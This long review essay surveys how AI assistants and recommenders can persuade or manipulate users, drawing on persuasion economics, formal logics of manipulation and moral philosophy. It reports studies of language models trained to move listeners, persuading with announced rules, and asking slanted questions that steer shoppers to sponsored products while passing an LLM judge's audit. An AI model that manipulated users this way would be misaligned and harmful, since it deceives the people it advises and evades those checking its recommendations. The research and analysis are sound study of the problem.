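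Commissions complicate Maya's case because the platform advising her is paid by the sellers it chooses among. Lee (2021), in *Optimal Recommender System Design*, imagines Amazon choosing which of two insect sprays to show as a sponsored product. Each spray is more likely than not to be a bad match, so the customer buys neither without advice. If Amazon always sponsored the highest bidder's spray, the customer would learn only that one seller had paid more. He would ignore the placement, and the sellers would have no reason to pay for it. So Amazon gives a seller a discount if its spray matches the customer and charges it extra if it doesn't. The discount that earns Amazon the most makes the placement just informative enough for him to buy, which again leaves him indifferent between buying and not buying.

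Lee also finds that letting the platform learn more about its sellers harms consumers if the new data make it more profitable to favour sellers who pay well, and helps them if the data make this less profitable. So commissions alone do not determine how bad the advice will be. In the example of the sprays, the platform has no reason to be more helpful than the sale requires. It may have a reason if sellers earn more from well-matched customers, for instance because those customers are more likely to buy again. Sellers will then pay more to be recommended to them, and the platform will earn more by matching people well.

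### Users who take advice at face value

Now suppose Maya believes every recommendation. The assistant has no reason to be selective, so it recommends the pair every time and she buys every time. Her expected payoff is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so she would be better off if she had never asked, even though her tastes, the product and the assistant are the same as before.

Careful customers can sometimes protect credulous ones. If the assistant must use one rule for everybody and can only recommend a pair or stay silent, it sells to two thirds of all customers by recommending unsuitable pairs half the time. If it recommends every pair, only the credulous buy. The assistant therefore sells more with the first rule as long as the credulous make up less than two thirds of customers, and under that rule they break even like everyone else.

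This protection disappears if the assistant has two grades of praise. It can say "highly recommended" about every suitable pair and half of the unsuitable ones, and "recommended" about the rest. A careful customer works out that a pair that is only "recommended" never suits her, and she leaves. A credulous customer buys either way and loses 1/3 on average. The assistant doesn't need to know which kind of customer it is talking to, because the two kinds respond differently to the same wording. If it does know, it could use a different rule for each.

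Conradie and colleagues distinguish listeners in a similar way. A non-strategic listener believes what the speaker claims, while a strategic one applies the Tiglath Pileser principle and infers which states of the world could have led him to claim it. If Maya's assistant would say "this pair suits you" whether or not it did, she learns nothing by reasoning this way. A speaker who knows how his listener reasons can choose the claim that leads her to the wrong conclusion. If she knows that he is doing this, she often can't conclude anything about the facts without assuming more about how he behaves.

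Their example is a true story from Amsterdam, around 1950. A director of a large bank invited a small textile merchant he had never met to lunch. He asked the merchant's opinion of the economic climate, and over dessert he mentioned in passing that a firm that was an important customer of the merchant's was doing very well. The merchant said he was going to wash his hands, ran downstairs to a telephone booth, and stopped all deliveries to the firm. It went bankrupt two weeks later. The bank was its main creditor and had first claim on its stock.

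Nothing the merchant knew about the firm contradicted the director. He inferred the truth from how much trouble the bank had taken to tell him. In the formal version, an ordinary businessman thinks the bank always tries to seem knowledgeable. When the director asks for advice, the director appears to drop this pose, so the ordinary businessman trusts the rest of what he says. The merchant instead asked what the bank would gain if he believed the director.

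Few customers have that much insight into an assistant's motives, and a customer who is wrong about them may do as badly as a credulous one. Suppose Maya thinks that the assistant recommends unsuitable pairs half the time, but it now always recommends them. She thinks a recommended pair has an even chance of being suitable, buys every time and loses 1/3 on average. She reasons carefully from a correct prior, and her only mistake is about the assistant's rule. Over many purchases she could notice that the assistant never advises against anything, but she can't tell this from a single purchase.

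### Language models as persuaders

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can persuade in the way the theory describes. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, took human debates from four existing datasets and had one model argue for a claim while another played the receiver and reported its stance. Stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver further than weaker ones. Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with about three billion parameters, rewarding it for each shift towards the desired stance. Its results became comparable to those of much larger models, and the improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

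To check that the receivers behaved plausibly, Cheng and You had 45 people review 149 transcripts. The reviewers generally found that the receivers changed their minds in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. The models in the study are now old, so the measured levels matter less than the method. The receiver stayed fixed while the sender improved during training, so it never learned what rule the sender had come to follow, whereas the proof about listening assumes that the receiver knows this rule. This kind of training rewards a model for moving the listener, and would reward it equally for giving good information and for exploiting the listener's mistakes.

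*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the persuader announce its rule during the conversation. A car salesman, for instance, might say that if the car is bad, the customer should assume an 80% chance that he is lying about it. He then describes the car and walks the customer through the calculation. In tests on 100 scenarios, with language models as the listeners, GPT-5 succeeded 98% of the time when it had the relevant probabilities and used explicit calculations, compared with 63% when it made a simple appeal to the listener's preferences. When it had to work out the probabilities itself and made the same kind of argument in everyday language, it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 83% for the simple appeal.

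Announcing a rule is a clever way to do without prior commitment, but nothing forces the persuader to follow it. The persuader picks the most persuasive probabilities that still leave the listener willing to accept. If Maya's assistant announced one rule and followed another, she would be as badly off as if she had guessed the rule wrongly herself. A listener who checks the arithmetic but takes the rule on trust is still credulous, only now about the seller instead of the product. The study measured whether listeners accepted, and a high acceptance rate is compatible with either honest or dishonest rules.

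### Questions that leave something out

An assistant also chooses what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) shows how a question can steer a recommendation even if the user answers honestly and the recommender has no information about who is paying.

Li's example compares two pairs of headphones, each scored out of ten on three features. Pair B is much more comfortable, pair A is much better on a feature that the assistant doesn't ask about, and their batteries are equally good.

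| | Unmentioned feature | Comfort | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 9 | 4 | 6 | 103 |
| Pair B | 4 | 10 | 6 | 114 |
| First user's weights | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | |
| Second user's weights | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | |

A user's utility is the weighted sum of the scores, divided by ten, with a small deduction for the higher price. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Both users truthfully answer "comfort", and a recommender that updates by Bayes' theorem chooses B for both. B is the better choice for the second user, whose utility is 0.801 with B and 0.530 with A. The first user's utility is 0.525 with B and 0.760 with A, so the question lowers her utility by 0.235. An observer who saw only the products, the question, the answer and the recommendation could not tell the two users apart.

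Li then ran an experiment with simulated shoppers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote one question for each shopper under three sets of instructions. The neutral instructions were to ask about a useful trade-off. The mild commercial instructions added that the platform benefits if the user picks the sponsored product, but that the model should remain helpful. The targeted instructions were to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's. The same model then chose a product based on the question and the answer, without the commercial instructions or the sponsor's name.

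| Instruction | Sponsored product chosen (40 cases) | Average change in utility from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | – |
| Mild commercial | 40% | 0 |
| Targeted | 70% | −0.0547 |

The targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases, better in none, and left 28 unchanged. All the harm occurred in the 24 cases where the sponsored product was not the best one for the user. The average loss was 0.0912 in those cases, or about 0.055 across all 40. Replacing the language model with a fixed Bayesian formula gave almost the same loss, 0.0540, and a second language model made the same choices as the first from all 120 questions and answers. So the loss came from the information the recommender received, not from a quirk in how one model reasoned.

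The mild instruction changed no choices. In 39 of its 40 cases, the model's questions still covered both features that distinguished the products. Telling the model that the platform would profit did not by itself lead to slanted questions.

These results fit the proof about listening, with the recommender as the listener. The Bayesian recommender can't expect, by its own prior, to do worse with an honest answer than with no answer. The targeted question harms the user only by comparison with the neutral one, much as the seller's favourite fitting test harms Maya only by comparison with full disclosure. In both cases, someone has withheld useful information by choosing a poor test. A recommender that detected the problem could ask another question. Li tried a safeguard that calculates the largest loss any user who gave the same answer might suffer, and asks a second, neutral question if that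 loss exceeds 0.05. The safeguard accepted the first recommendation in 34 of 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 of 40 after a targeted one. The second question almost eliminated the losses, but asking it first would have worked equally well.

An auditor who checks only the final recommendation would not notice that the question left out the main trade-off. A language model acting as judge found the recommendation consistent with the conversation in all 20 targeted cases it was given, although five of them left the user more than 0.05 worse off than her best option would have. When Li had the model check whether the question covered the main trade-off, it detected the omission in all 20 cases.

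Li acknowledges three limits of the experiment. The shoppers' weights are invented, so the losses do not measure harm to real people. All the product categories share one template, in which each product is strong on one feature and they tie on a third. The only harmful questions came from a model explicitly told to leave something out. The experiment shows that an honest answer to a slanted question can be enough to misdirect a sale, but it does not estimate how often commercial assistants ask such questions.

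### When nobody is steering

The same arithmetic can apply without a seller. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) considers a recommender designed only to give each user what she likes, but which measures her tastes imperfectly. Mathematically, the recommender corresponds to Maya and the measurement error to the fitting test.

Suppose that, of 300 users, 100 care most about battery life and 200 about comfort. The recommender's data correctly label the 100 battery lovers but mislabel half of the comfort lovers as battery lovers. Only half of the 200 users labelled as battery lovers really are, so long-lasting headphones and comfortable ones would each suit 100 of them. If the recommender breaks this tie in favour of battery life, it will recommend long-lasting headphones to twice as many people as want them. Haupt proves that,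 depending on the pattern of errors, a product preferred by a minority can get any share of recommendations from zero to twice the minority's share of users.

Haupt also states a theorem that if the errors are symmetric between the two groups, the minority's product is never recommended to a larger share of users than the minority makes up. This is true if the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, and in that case the majority is also better served. It isn't true in general. Suppose the recommender identifies each user's preference correctly with probability 80%. It will identify 80 of the 100 battery lovers and mistake 40 of the 200 comfort lovers for them. Two thirds of the 120 users it identifies as battery lovers really are, so it is right to recommend long-lasting headphones to all of them. That is 40% of users, although only a third prefer such headphones,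 and the recommender serves both groups equally well.

If an auditor found that a shop recommended one pair to twice as many people as wanted it, the auditor might suspect that the shop earned a commission on that pair. The pattern would be the same if the shop earned no commission and was doing its best with poor data, so the auditor would also have to find out how the recommender measured what people wanted.

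## When does persuasion become manipulation, and when is it wrong?

Suppose an auditor finds that a shop steered its customers towards one pair of headphones on purpose. The customers have a complaint if the shop manipulated them, but they may not otherwise, because any good salesman steers people on purpose. People who call influence manipulation usually mean that something is wrong with it, but philosophers and logicians disagree about what. Some think manipulation has to be hidden, some that it has to trick or pressure people, and some that it has to work against their interests.

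### Manipulation as the concealed use of someone

Leturc and Bonnet think manipulation has to be hidden. By their definition, a manipulator deliberately uses another agent as an instrument and deliberately conceals this from her. Using her as an instrument means getting her to do something or keeping her from doing it.

Their logic, KBE, has operators for knowledge (K) and belief (B) and two operators for action. Eᵢφ means that agent i's actions lead to φ, whether or not i was aiming at φ. Eᵢᵈφ means that i brings about φ deliberately. In their insurance example, the driver brings about both the crash and the death (E), but only the crash deliberately (Eᵈ).

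A KBE model gives each agent a list of aims in each possible world. Each aim is the set of worlds in which the agent achieves it, and φ is a deliberate effect when the set of worlds where φ is true is on the list. Deliberate effects always come about, since Eᵢᵈφ implies Eᵢφ and Eᵢφ implies φ. An agent also knows whether it is bringing about an effect deliberately. But deliberately bringing about φ and ψ together doesn't imply deliberately bringing about each of them. If it did, an agent that did anything deliberately would also deliberately bring about everything that followed from it, including necessary truths such as 2 + 2 = 4.

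People often fail to notice what influenced them. Suppose the assistant recommends a pair openly and honestly, but Maya is distracted and never realises that she bought it because of the recommendation. Her ignorance was a side effect that the assistant did not intend, so the assistant has not manipulated her.

The basic formula for manipulation is this:

Eᵢᵈ(Eⱼφ ∧ ¬KⱼEᵢᵈEⱼφ)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Let i be the assistant, j Maya and φ "Maya has bought the headphones". Eⱼφ means that Maya's actions lead to the purchase, and EᵢᵈEⱼφ means that the assistant deliberately gets her to act that way. ¬KⱼEᵢᵈEⱼφ means that she does not know the assistant is doing this. The whole formula means that the assistant deliberately brings about a situation in which Maya buys the headphones without knowing that the assistant is deliberately getting her to buy them.

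Leturc and Bonnet vary the formula according to what happens to the victim.

| Type | What happens | Her part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Soft constructive | she does something, deliberately or not | Eⱼφ |
| Strong constructive | she does it deliberately | Eⱼᵈφ |
| Soft destructive | she does not do it | ¬Eⱼφ |
| Strong destructive | she does not do it deliberately | ¬Eⱼᵈφ |

Each type has two versions, because the manipulator may keep the truth from the victim's knowledge or from her beliefs, which makes eight in all. Keeping it from her beliefs is harder. If Maya is convinced that the assistant is steering her but can't be certain, she believes it without knowing it. (The labels are a little misleading for the destructive types. It takes more to keep someone from doing a thing at all than to keep her from doing it deliberately, yet Leturc and Bonnet call the former "soft".)

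A manipulator may aim at several things together, and the logic provides no way to separate them. The full definition therefore lets the manipulator's aim include one further statement from a finite list of statements that agents can reason about. An auditor could use the definition to prove that an assistant had manipulated Maya, but to prove that it had not, the auditor would have to assume that the list covered everything the assistant might be aiming at.

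Leturc and Bonnet also prove a version of the maxim that someone who acts through another acts himself. If i deliberately gets j to bring about φ, then i's own actions lead to φ. So if the assistant manipulates Maya into buying, its operator can't claim the purchase was entirely her own doing.

### A seller and four worlds

They test the definition on a seller who tells an online customer that she can trust him, that she won't find a better product anywhere, and that she is free to check for herself. Social psychologists have found that telling people they are free to do something can make them much more likely to do what the speaker wants. The model has four worlds.

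| World | Does she trust him? | Does she buy? | What the seller does | Worlds she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | yes | yes | builds trust to get her to buy | w, v |
| v | yes | yes | does not deliberately get her to buy | w, v |
| u | no | yes | gets her to buy, and she knows it | u |
| a | no | no | makes no sale | a |

In w, the seller deliberately gets her to buy. She can't tell w from v, where he doesn't, so she doesn't know what he is doing. In w, he also aims to keep her ignorant. The formula is therefore true in w, and he has manipulated her.

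The formula is also true in v, where it should be false. The part inside the brackets, "she buys and doesn't know that he is deliberately getting her to", is true only in w and v, which are also the only worlds where she trusts him. In v he deliberately wins her trust, so the set containing w and v is one of his aims there. In this logic an aim is just a set of worlds, so wanting her trust is the same aim as wanting her to buy without knowing why. A seller who only wanted customers to trust him would therefore count as a manipulator.

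One repair is to require EᵢᵈEⱼφ separately, so that the seller must deliberately get her to buy as well as bring about the combination. The added condition holds in w and u but not in v, so only the seller in w still counts as manipulating her. Another repair is to add a world where she trusts him and doesn't buy, which Leturc and Bonnet left out to keep the example readable. Trust and secret steering would then hold in different sets of worlds. But the same confusion could return in any model that lacks the world separating two aims, and a modeller can't always tell in advance which worlds are needed.

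### Secret help and open recommendations

The definition doesn't require harm. Suppose a friend gets Maya to come to a restaurant for her surprise party and makes sure she doesn't know why. Under the definition, the friend has manipulated her. An assistant also manipulates her if it quietly moves the pair with the best battery to the top of the list because it knows she wants a good battery.

Leturc and Bonnet quote the political theorist Robert Goodin, who says a manipulator deceptively influences someone and so causes that person to act "contrary to his putative will", meaning against what we would assume the person wants. Leturc and Bonnet's own definition keeps the secrecy but drops the condition about the person's will. Restoring that condition would exclude the party from the definition, because Maya would presumably want to be there. However, KBE can't express the condition because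 the logic has no operator for what anyone wants.

The same gap causes more trouble for their definition of coercion, which they describe as influence by pressure and without concealment:

Eᵢᵈ(Eⱼᵈφ ∧ KⱼEᵢᵈEⱼᵈφ)

This means that i deliberately brings it about that j deliberately does φ and knows that i is deliberately getting her to. Their example is a robber with a gun, who makes sure his victim understands the situation. But the formula has no term for a threat or any other kind of pressure. In world u, the customer buys without trusting the seller and knows that he is deliberately getting her to buy. The formula is true there, so he counts as coercing her, although the model contains no threat.

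Suppose the assistant tells Maya, "I'd like you to buy this pair, and I earn a commission if you do. Here are the test results." The results are excellent and she buys the pair. If the message was sure to work, and the assistant deliberately brought about both her purchase and her knowledge of its aim, the formula is true, so KBE classifies this as coercion even though it is about as transparent as persuasion can be.

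There are two obvious ways to add the missing pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* proposes that someone who is aware of the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who is aware but does not assent has been coerced. A logic could include an operator for assent. The same paper cites the philosopher Allen Wood, who defines coercion as reducing a person's acceptable choices to one. EVAL, which can express choices and bad outcomes, comes close to saying this:

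Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗ[i:dstit]X □(¬choose(aⱼ) → badⱼ)

This says that i knows that it sees to it that any choice other than a will go badly for j. The condition should also require that j still has another choice, to exclude trivial cases. The robber satisfies this condition. The candid assistant doesn't, because Maya can still leave without penalty. Someone who warns her about ice on the path doesn't satisfy it either, because the ice would be there whether or not he mentioned it.

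### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known philosophical defence of the view that manipulation is covert. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Deception is one way to influence someone covertly, since planting a false belief hides what is really going on.

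Their argument starts from the fact that people are influenced all the time without feeling manipulated. Usually they can notice an influence, think about it and allow for it, and it becomes part of their own explanation of why they acted. They can't do this with an influence they don't know about. This is why people who later discover they were manipulated feel "played", whereas victims of coercion knew about the constraints all along and resent them.

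The standard objection is that some manipulation is visible. Anne Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, describes Janice, who has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father thinks she should save her money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Janice may see exactly what he is doing and still give in.

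Susser and colleagues answer that in such cases the manipulator is usually trying to hide his strategy and failing. We call someone manipulative if he often makes such attempts, but strictly speaking he succeeds only when his target is unaware. This is plausible for Janice's father, who would probably prefer her not to notice. It is less plausible for an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in which a teenager openly nags a parent for a new phone. Defenders of the hidden-influence view could say that nagging is pressure and not manipulation, but that is a narrower use of "manipulation" than the usual one, though a reasonable one.

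Ashton and Franklin agree with the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. On this view, someone can know that they are being manipulated, and even how, and still fall for it. Maya might know that the countdown clock on a shopping page is there to hurry her and hurry anyway. But this view gives up a clear boundary between manipulation and ordinary temptation, so its supporters need another way to tell them apart.

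If secrecy does matter, one also has to say what must be secret. Leturc and Bonnet say that ordinary advertising isn't manipulation, because the advertiser doesn't hide the attempt to sell, but that it becomes manipulation if the advertiser uses subliminal images. Their formula doesn't quite capture this, because it depends on whether the buyer knows that the advertiser is getting her to buy, not on whether she knows how. A buyer who was sure that the advertisement would win her over, but didn't know that a hidden image was responsible, would not count as manipulated under their definition. Neither would Maya if the assistant announced that it would sell her the headphones and then did so by lying about the battery.

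For AI systems there is the opposite danger, that nearly everything will count as hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* considers four elements that a definition might include:

- an incentive, meaning that the system scores better in training if it changes people;
- intent;
- covertness;
- harm.

The paper treats covertness as a likely requirement for manipulation but notes that people may not know how a recommender decides, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. It isn't clear which kind of ignorance should matter. Maya couldn't explain how any shopping assistant works, including one that gave her excellent advice. Researchers also can't simply ask people whether a system influenced them without their noticing, since the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

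The case of Janice also helps to choose between the two repairs to the definition of coercion. By the test of awareness and assent, her father has coerced her, because she is aware of what he is doing and doesn't assent to it. That seems too strong, since he hasn't created a penalty for going to Brazil. If he would worry anyway, he has only talked to her at length about his worry. The condition written in EVAL seems better because it doesn't count this as coercion.

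The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls much of AI's influence benign or even beneficial, and defines manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour "without their full awareness or consent". If both awareness and consent must be missing, then Janice's father didn't manipulate her, because she was aware. If it is enough for either to be missing, then he did, but so did the friend who planned the surprise party. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies manipulative tactics in language models, leaves open whether manipulation must be covert, saying only that it "often operates covertly". That is probably the most accurate short description, but "often" is too vague to use in a proof about a single purchase.

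### Trickery, weakness and self-interest

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. According to Noggle, to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires, emotions or attention fall short of certain ideals, as the manipulator sees them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it settles on something that matters little to the decision.

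This account handles Maya's case well. The assistant knows that the battery fails, so when it gets her to believe that the battery lasts, it makes her fall short by its own standards. This is true whether it lies or makes the true remark about the award. The account even covers the optimist in EVAL whom the award remark did not deceive about the battery, because she no longer had a true and relevant belief that should have guided her. It also covers the assistant that flusters its customer, a case EVAL can't represent. *Interpersonal Manipulation* rejects the account but grants that it fits many standard cases and avoids the counterexamples that damaged accounts based on hidden influence.

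Nagging is a problem for Noggle's account too, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false belief or unsuitable emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle widens the account so that manipulation means getting someone to make a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice (one made against one's own better judgement). A parent who gives in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea makes an akratic choice. But some parents will have sensibly decided that buying the phone is worth it for a quiet house, and it isn't obvious what mistake they have made.

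Barnhill objects that Noggle's original account covers too much. In two invented scenes, advisers of President George W. Bush want him to approve policies he is unsure about. One adviser flatters his image of himself as a man who makes tough decisions. The other tells him that looking tough will get him re-elected. Barnhill counts only the flattery as manipulation. The appeal to re-election may lead Bush to act worse than he should, and so to fall short of an ideal, but it does so by serving his own interests.

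Barnhill therefore adds that manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in their self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. In plainer terms, it makes them give in to a weakness. The word "typically" covers cases like that of a stubborn heart patient who refuses his medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. Taking the medicine is good for him, but Barnhill still calls this manipulation, since doing what people want because they flirt with you is typically not in your interest.

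Barnhill gives another pair of cases, closer to shopping. Someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing because the smell makes buyers more likely to make an offer. A bakery puts fresh cookies by an open window so that passersby will smell them and come in. She counts the house seller as manipulating people but not the bakery. One natural explanation is that the smell is a good reason to want a cookie but a poor reason to want a house, and that mistakenly buying a house costs much more than mistakenly buying a cookie.

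The accounts give different verdicts on some simple cases. The table assumes that Janice's father thinks her guilt excessive.

| Case | KBE | Hidden influence | Noggle (1996) | Barnhill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant announces that it is getting Maya to buy, then lies about the battery | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Janice sees through the guilt trip and cancels anyway | no | no | yes | yes |
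| A salesman openly urges Maya to use a pair for a month and then demand a refund, which he considers greedy | no | no | yes | no |
| The assistant secretly lists the best pair for Maya first, knowing that she tends to pick the top one | yes | probably | no | no |

Barnhill's account comes closest to addressing persuasion against someone's interests, because it is the only one of the four that mentions interests. It would also be the hardest to formalise. A logician would need operators for ideals of desire and emotion, and a class of similar situations in which to judge what "typically" happens. The nurse manipulates her patient if that class is "doing what a flirtatious person asks", but not if it is "taking medicine that a nurse recommends".

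A few philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. Felicia Ackerman and, more recently, Shlomo Cohen argue that the word covers a cluster of features, such as secrecy, pressure and playing on weaknesses, none of which is necessary. If they are right, no formula could match the ordinary concept exactly, and KBE's could only replace it with a neater one. In later work, Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable.

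### Harm is not the same as wrong

Suppose a charity's assistant openly asks Maya to donate the $200 she has saved for headphones and gives her accurate figures on what the money will do. She thinks about it overnight, donates, and goes without headphones for a year. If her interests are her own well-being, she is worse off, as the assistant knew she would be. But it has not wronged her, because she understood the request and what she would give up, and she could easily have refused.

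This case satisfies the six-line condition proposed earlier for persuading someone against her interests if "bad for her" refers to her well-being. The assistant knowingly gives her a belief that leads her to a choice that leaves her worse off, and she had an option that was better for her. If "bad" refers to her preferences among outcomes, the condition is not met, because she preferred the outcome in which the charity got the money. So the condition may be met when a person is left worse off but not wronged. KBE does worse, since it classifies the open request as coercion if the request was sure to succeed.

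Now suppose Maya wants the loudest headphones on sale, which would damage her hearing. Her shopping assistant falsely tells her that they have sold out, so she buys a quieter pair, keeps her hearing and is glad of it. The six-line condition fails because nothing went badly for her. She could still reasonably object if she found out, because the assistant decided for her when it could have told her about the danger and let her decide.

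The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Harm makes manipulation worse, but helping someone doesn't by itself excuse it, so something other than harm must explain why it is wrong.

The most popular explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it undermines autonomy, a person's control over her own decisions. Sarah Buss argues against this because a manipulator normally leaves the victim to make her own choice and depends on her making it. She also argues that autonomous people wouldn't always reject manipulation, which plays a large and sometimes welcome part in romance. One reply is that a person with false beliefs can still choose, but is less able to achieve the ends she has chosen. This fits Maya, who wanted a battery that lasted and was less able to get one after the assistant's advice.

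Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, make a different objection to Susser and colleagues. They argue that empirical tests are needed to show that manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy. This seems right about the technology's general effect on users, but the objection is weaker in a single case where someone already knows what a customer was trying to get and how a lie kept her from getting it.

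Massimo Renzo argues that manipulation is wrong because of how the manipulator uses the victim's reasoning. The victim still responds to reasons, but the manipulator has arranged things so that her doing so serves his ends. This fits the lie about the battery very well, since Maya reasoned correctly from what she believed and the assistant relied on her to do so. Renzo applies the same idea to manipulation for the victim's own good. The assistant that lied about the loud headphones aimed at Maya's well-being, but it still imposed that goal on her.

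How wrong manipulation is depends on the circumstances. If an interrogator could find a hidden bomb only by manipulating the terrorist who planted it, most people would want him to do so. On one common view, there is always some moral reason against manipulation, but other reasons can outweigh it. This explains why it would be better for the interrogator to use an honest method if he had one. Marcia Baron holds that in some settings there is no reason against manipulation, as when a play works on its audience's emotions. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to put one another at ease. But his definition is broad, and the examples that make manipulation look harmless have little in common with selling someone a poor battery.

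### What Maya can ask of an adviser

Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some right that people have anyway, never simply because it is manipulation. If she is right, we can list what an assistant owes Maya without first defining "manipulation". At least five conditions seem reasonable.

Honesty is the least controversial, but it has to cover more than the truth of individual sentences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about several real, recent crashes. The remark about the award was also true but misleading. An honest adviser doesn't try, by any means, to make someone believe something it thinks is false.

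Even that isn't enough for the optimist, who ended up with no false belief about the battery. Her complaint is about loyalty. An adviser who knew what she wanted, and knew that this pair didn't have it, should have told her. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is immoral when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and these terms vary. A customer at a flea market expects the stallholder to praise his goods and leave her to find the faults, but she doesn't expect this of an assistant that offers to find the best pair for her. Disclosing the commission would make the relationship clearer, but the optimist still wouldn't know about the battery.

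Consent can make otherwise wrongful influence acceptable. People go to films to have their emotions manipulated, and poker players agree to a game in which others will bluff. Maya might ask an assistant to talk her out of impulse purchases by any means that works. But she has to consent freely and in advance. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, and by the same reasoning an assistant can't make its methods acceptable by steering her into clicking "agree".

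An adviser should also respect her reasoning. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. The philosopher Michael Klenk similarly defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator doesn't care whether his method shows the other person real reasons to do what he wants. An assistant that kept whatever phrases sold the most headphones would fit this description even if some of them were true. An adviser can still appeal to emotion while respecting someone's reasoning. A frightening picture of a smoker's lungs may give her no new information, but it can help her take seriously something she already knows.

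The remaining condition concerns what an assistant does with private knowledge. Maya told the assistant that she wanted an all-day battery so that it could find her one, but it used that preference to choose its lie. Susser and colleagues worry especially about knowledge that people never meant to give. Data collectors can find out what a particular person fears or hopes for, when she is short of money, and when she is easiest to influence.

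In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers. A fair rule might be that an adviser may use what it knows about Maya to find what suits her, but not to find the moment or phrase she is least able to resist.

The charity's request for a donation meets all five conditions. The lie about the loud headphones fails the conditions of honesty and respect for her reasoning, even though it left her better off.

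### Can a nudged person still reason well?

Nudges are a hard case for the condition about reasoning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that predictably alters what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. For example, a surgeon can say that four in five patients are free of cancer five years after an operation, or that one in five still has it. The facts are the same, but the first wording makes patients more likely to agree to the operation.

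Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. If one of them deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. Likewise, the fact that every list of headphones needs a first item doesn't show that a shop may put any pair it likes there.

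Susser and colleagues divide nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or correct one. Nutrition labels are visible and help people think, so they aren't manipulative. Putting healthier food at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, though the benefits may justify it.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, questions whether the cafeteria exploits a weakness. Parmer argues that a nudge works through a person's disposition to decide by a heuristic, a simple rule that uses only some of the available information. Someone in the cafeteria may take the first dish that is good enough. Chocolate cake would taste better than an apple, but the apple is tasty enough, and comparing every dish would take up her lunch break. Many such rules are good, and she can set the rule aside when she sees a better way to decide, for instance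 if it is her birthday and she has been looking forward to cake. So a nudge can succeed while she reasons well. If Parmer is right, the cafeteria may not count as manipulative even by Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires the manipulator to exploit a weakness.

The argument holds only if the nudge leaves her able to notice when the rule no longer serves her. It also leads Parmer to worry that if designers can count on people to guide themselves sensibly, they can arrange a choice so that people guide themselves towards the designers' ends.

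Suppose Maya wants a comfortable pair with an all-day battery for under $100 and takes the first one on the list that qualifies. Two equally good pairs qualify, one at $70 and one at $95. The assistant lists the $95 pair first because it pays a higher commission, and Maya buys it. She has no false belief about the pair, and her rule for choosing is sensible, but she has paid $25 more than she had to because the assistant knew her rule. If the assistant had sorted the qualifying pairs from lowest to highest price, the same rule would have saved her the money.

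## Can a machine know, plan and intend in the sense these definitions need?

In the examples so far, we made up what Maya's assistant knows and wants. For one kind of program we don't have to, because it stores its picture of the user as a list of sentences that an auditor could read. *A Simple Framework for Cognitive Planning* (Fernandez Davila, Longin and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that works out what to say to a person so that she will form an intention. It does this by changing her beliefs, since what people decide to do depends partly on what they believe.

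### Beliefs on a list

In the planner's logic, every agent has a list of sentences called a belief base. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is on her list, and implicitly believes whatever follows from the list. The formula △ₕφ means that the human user h explicitly believes φ, and □ₘφ means that the machine m implicitly believes φ. (This □ is unrelated to the one that meant "in every history".)

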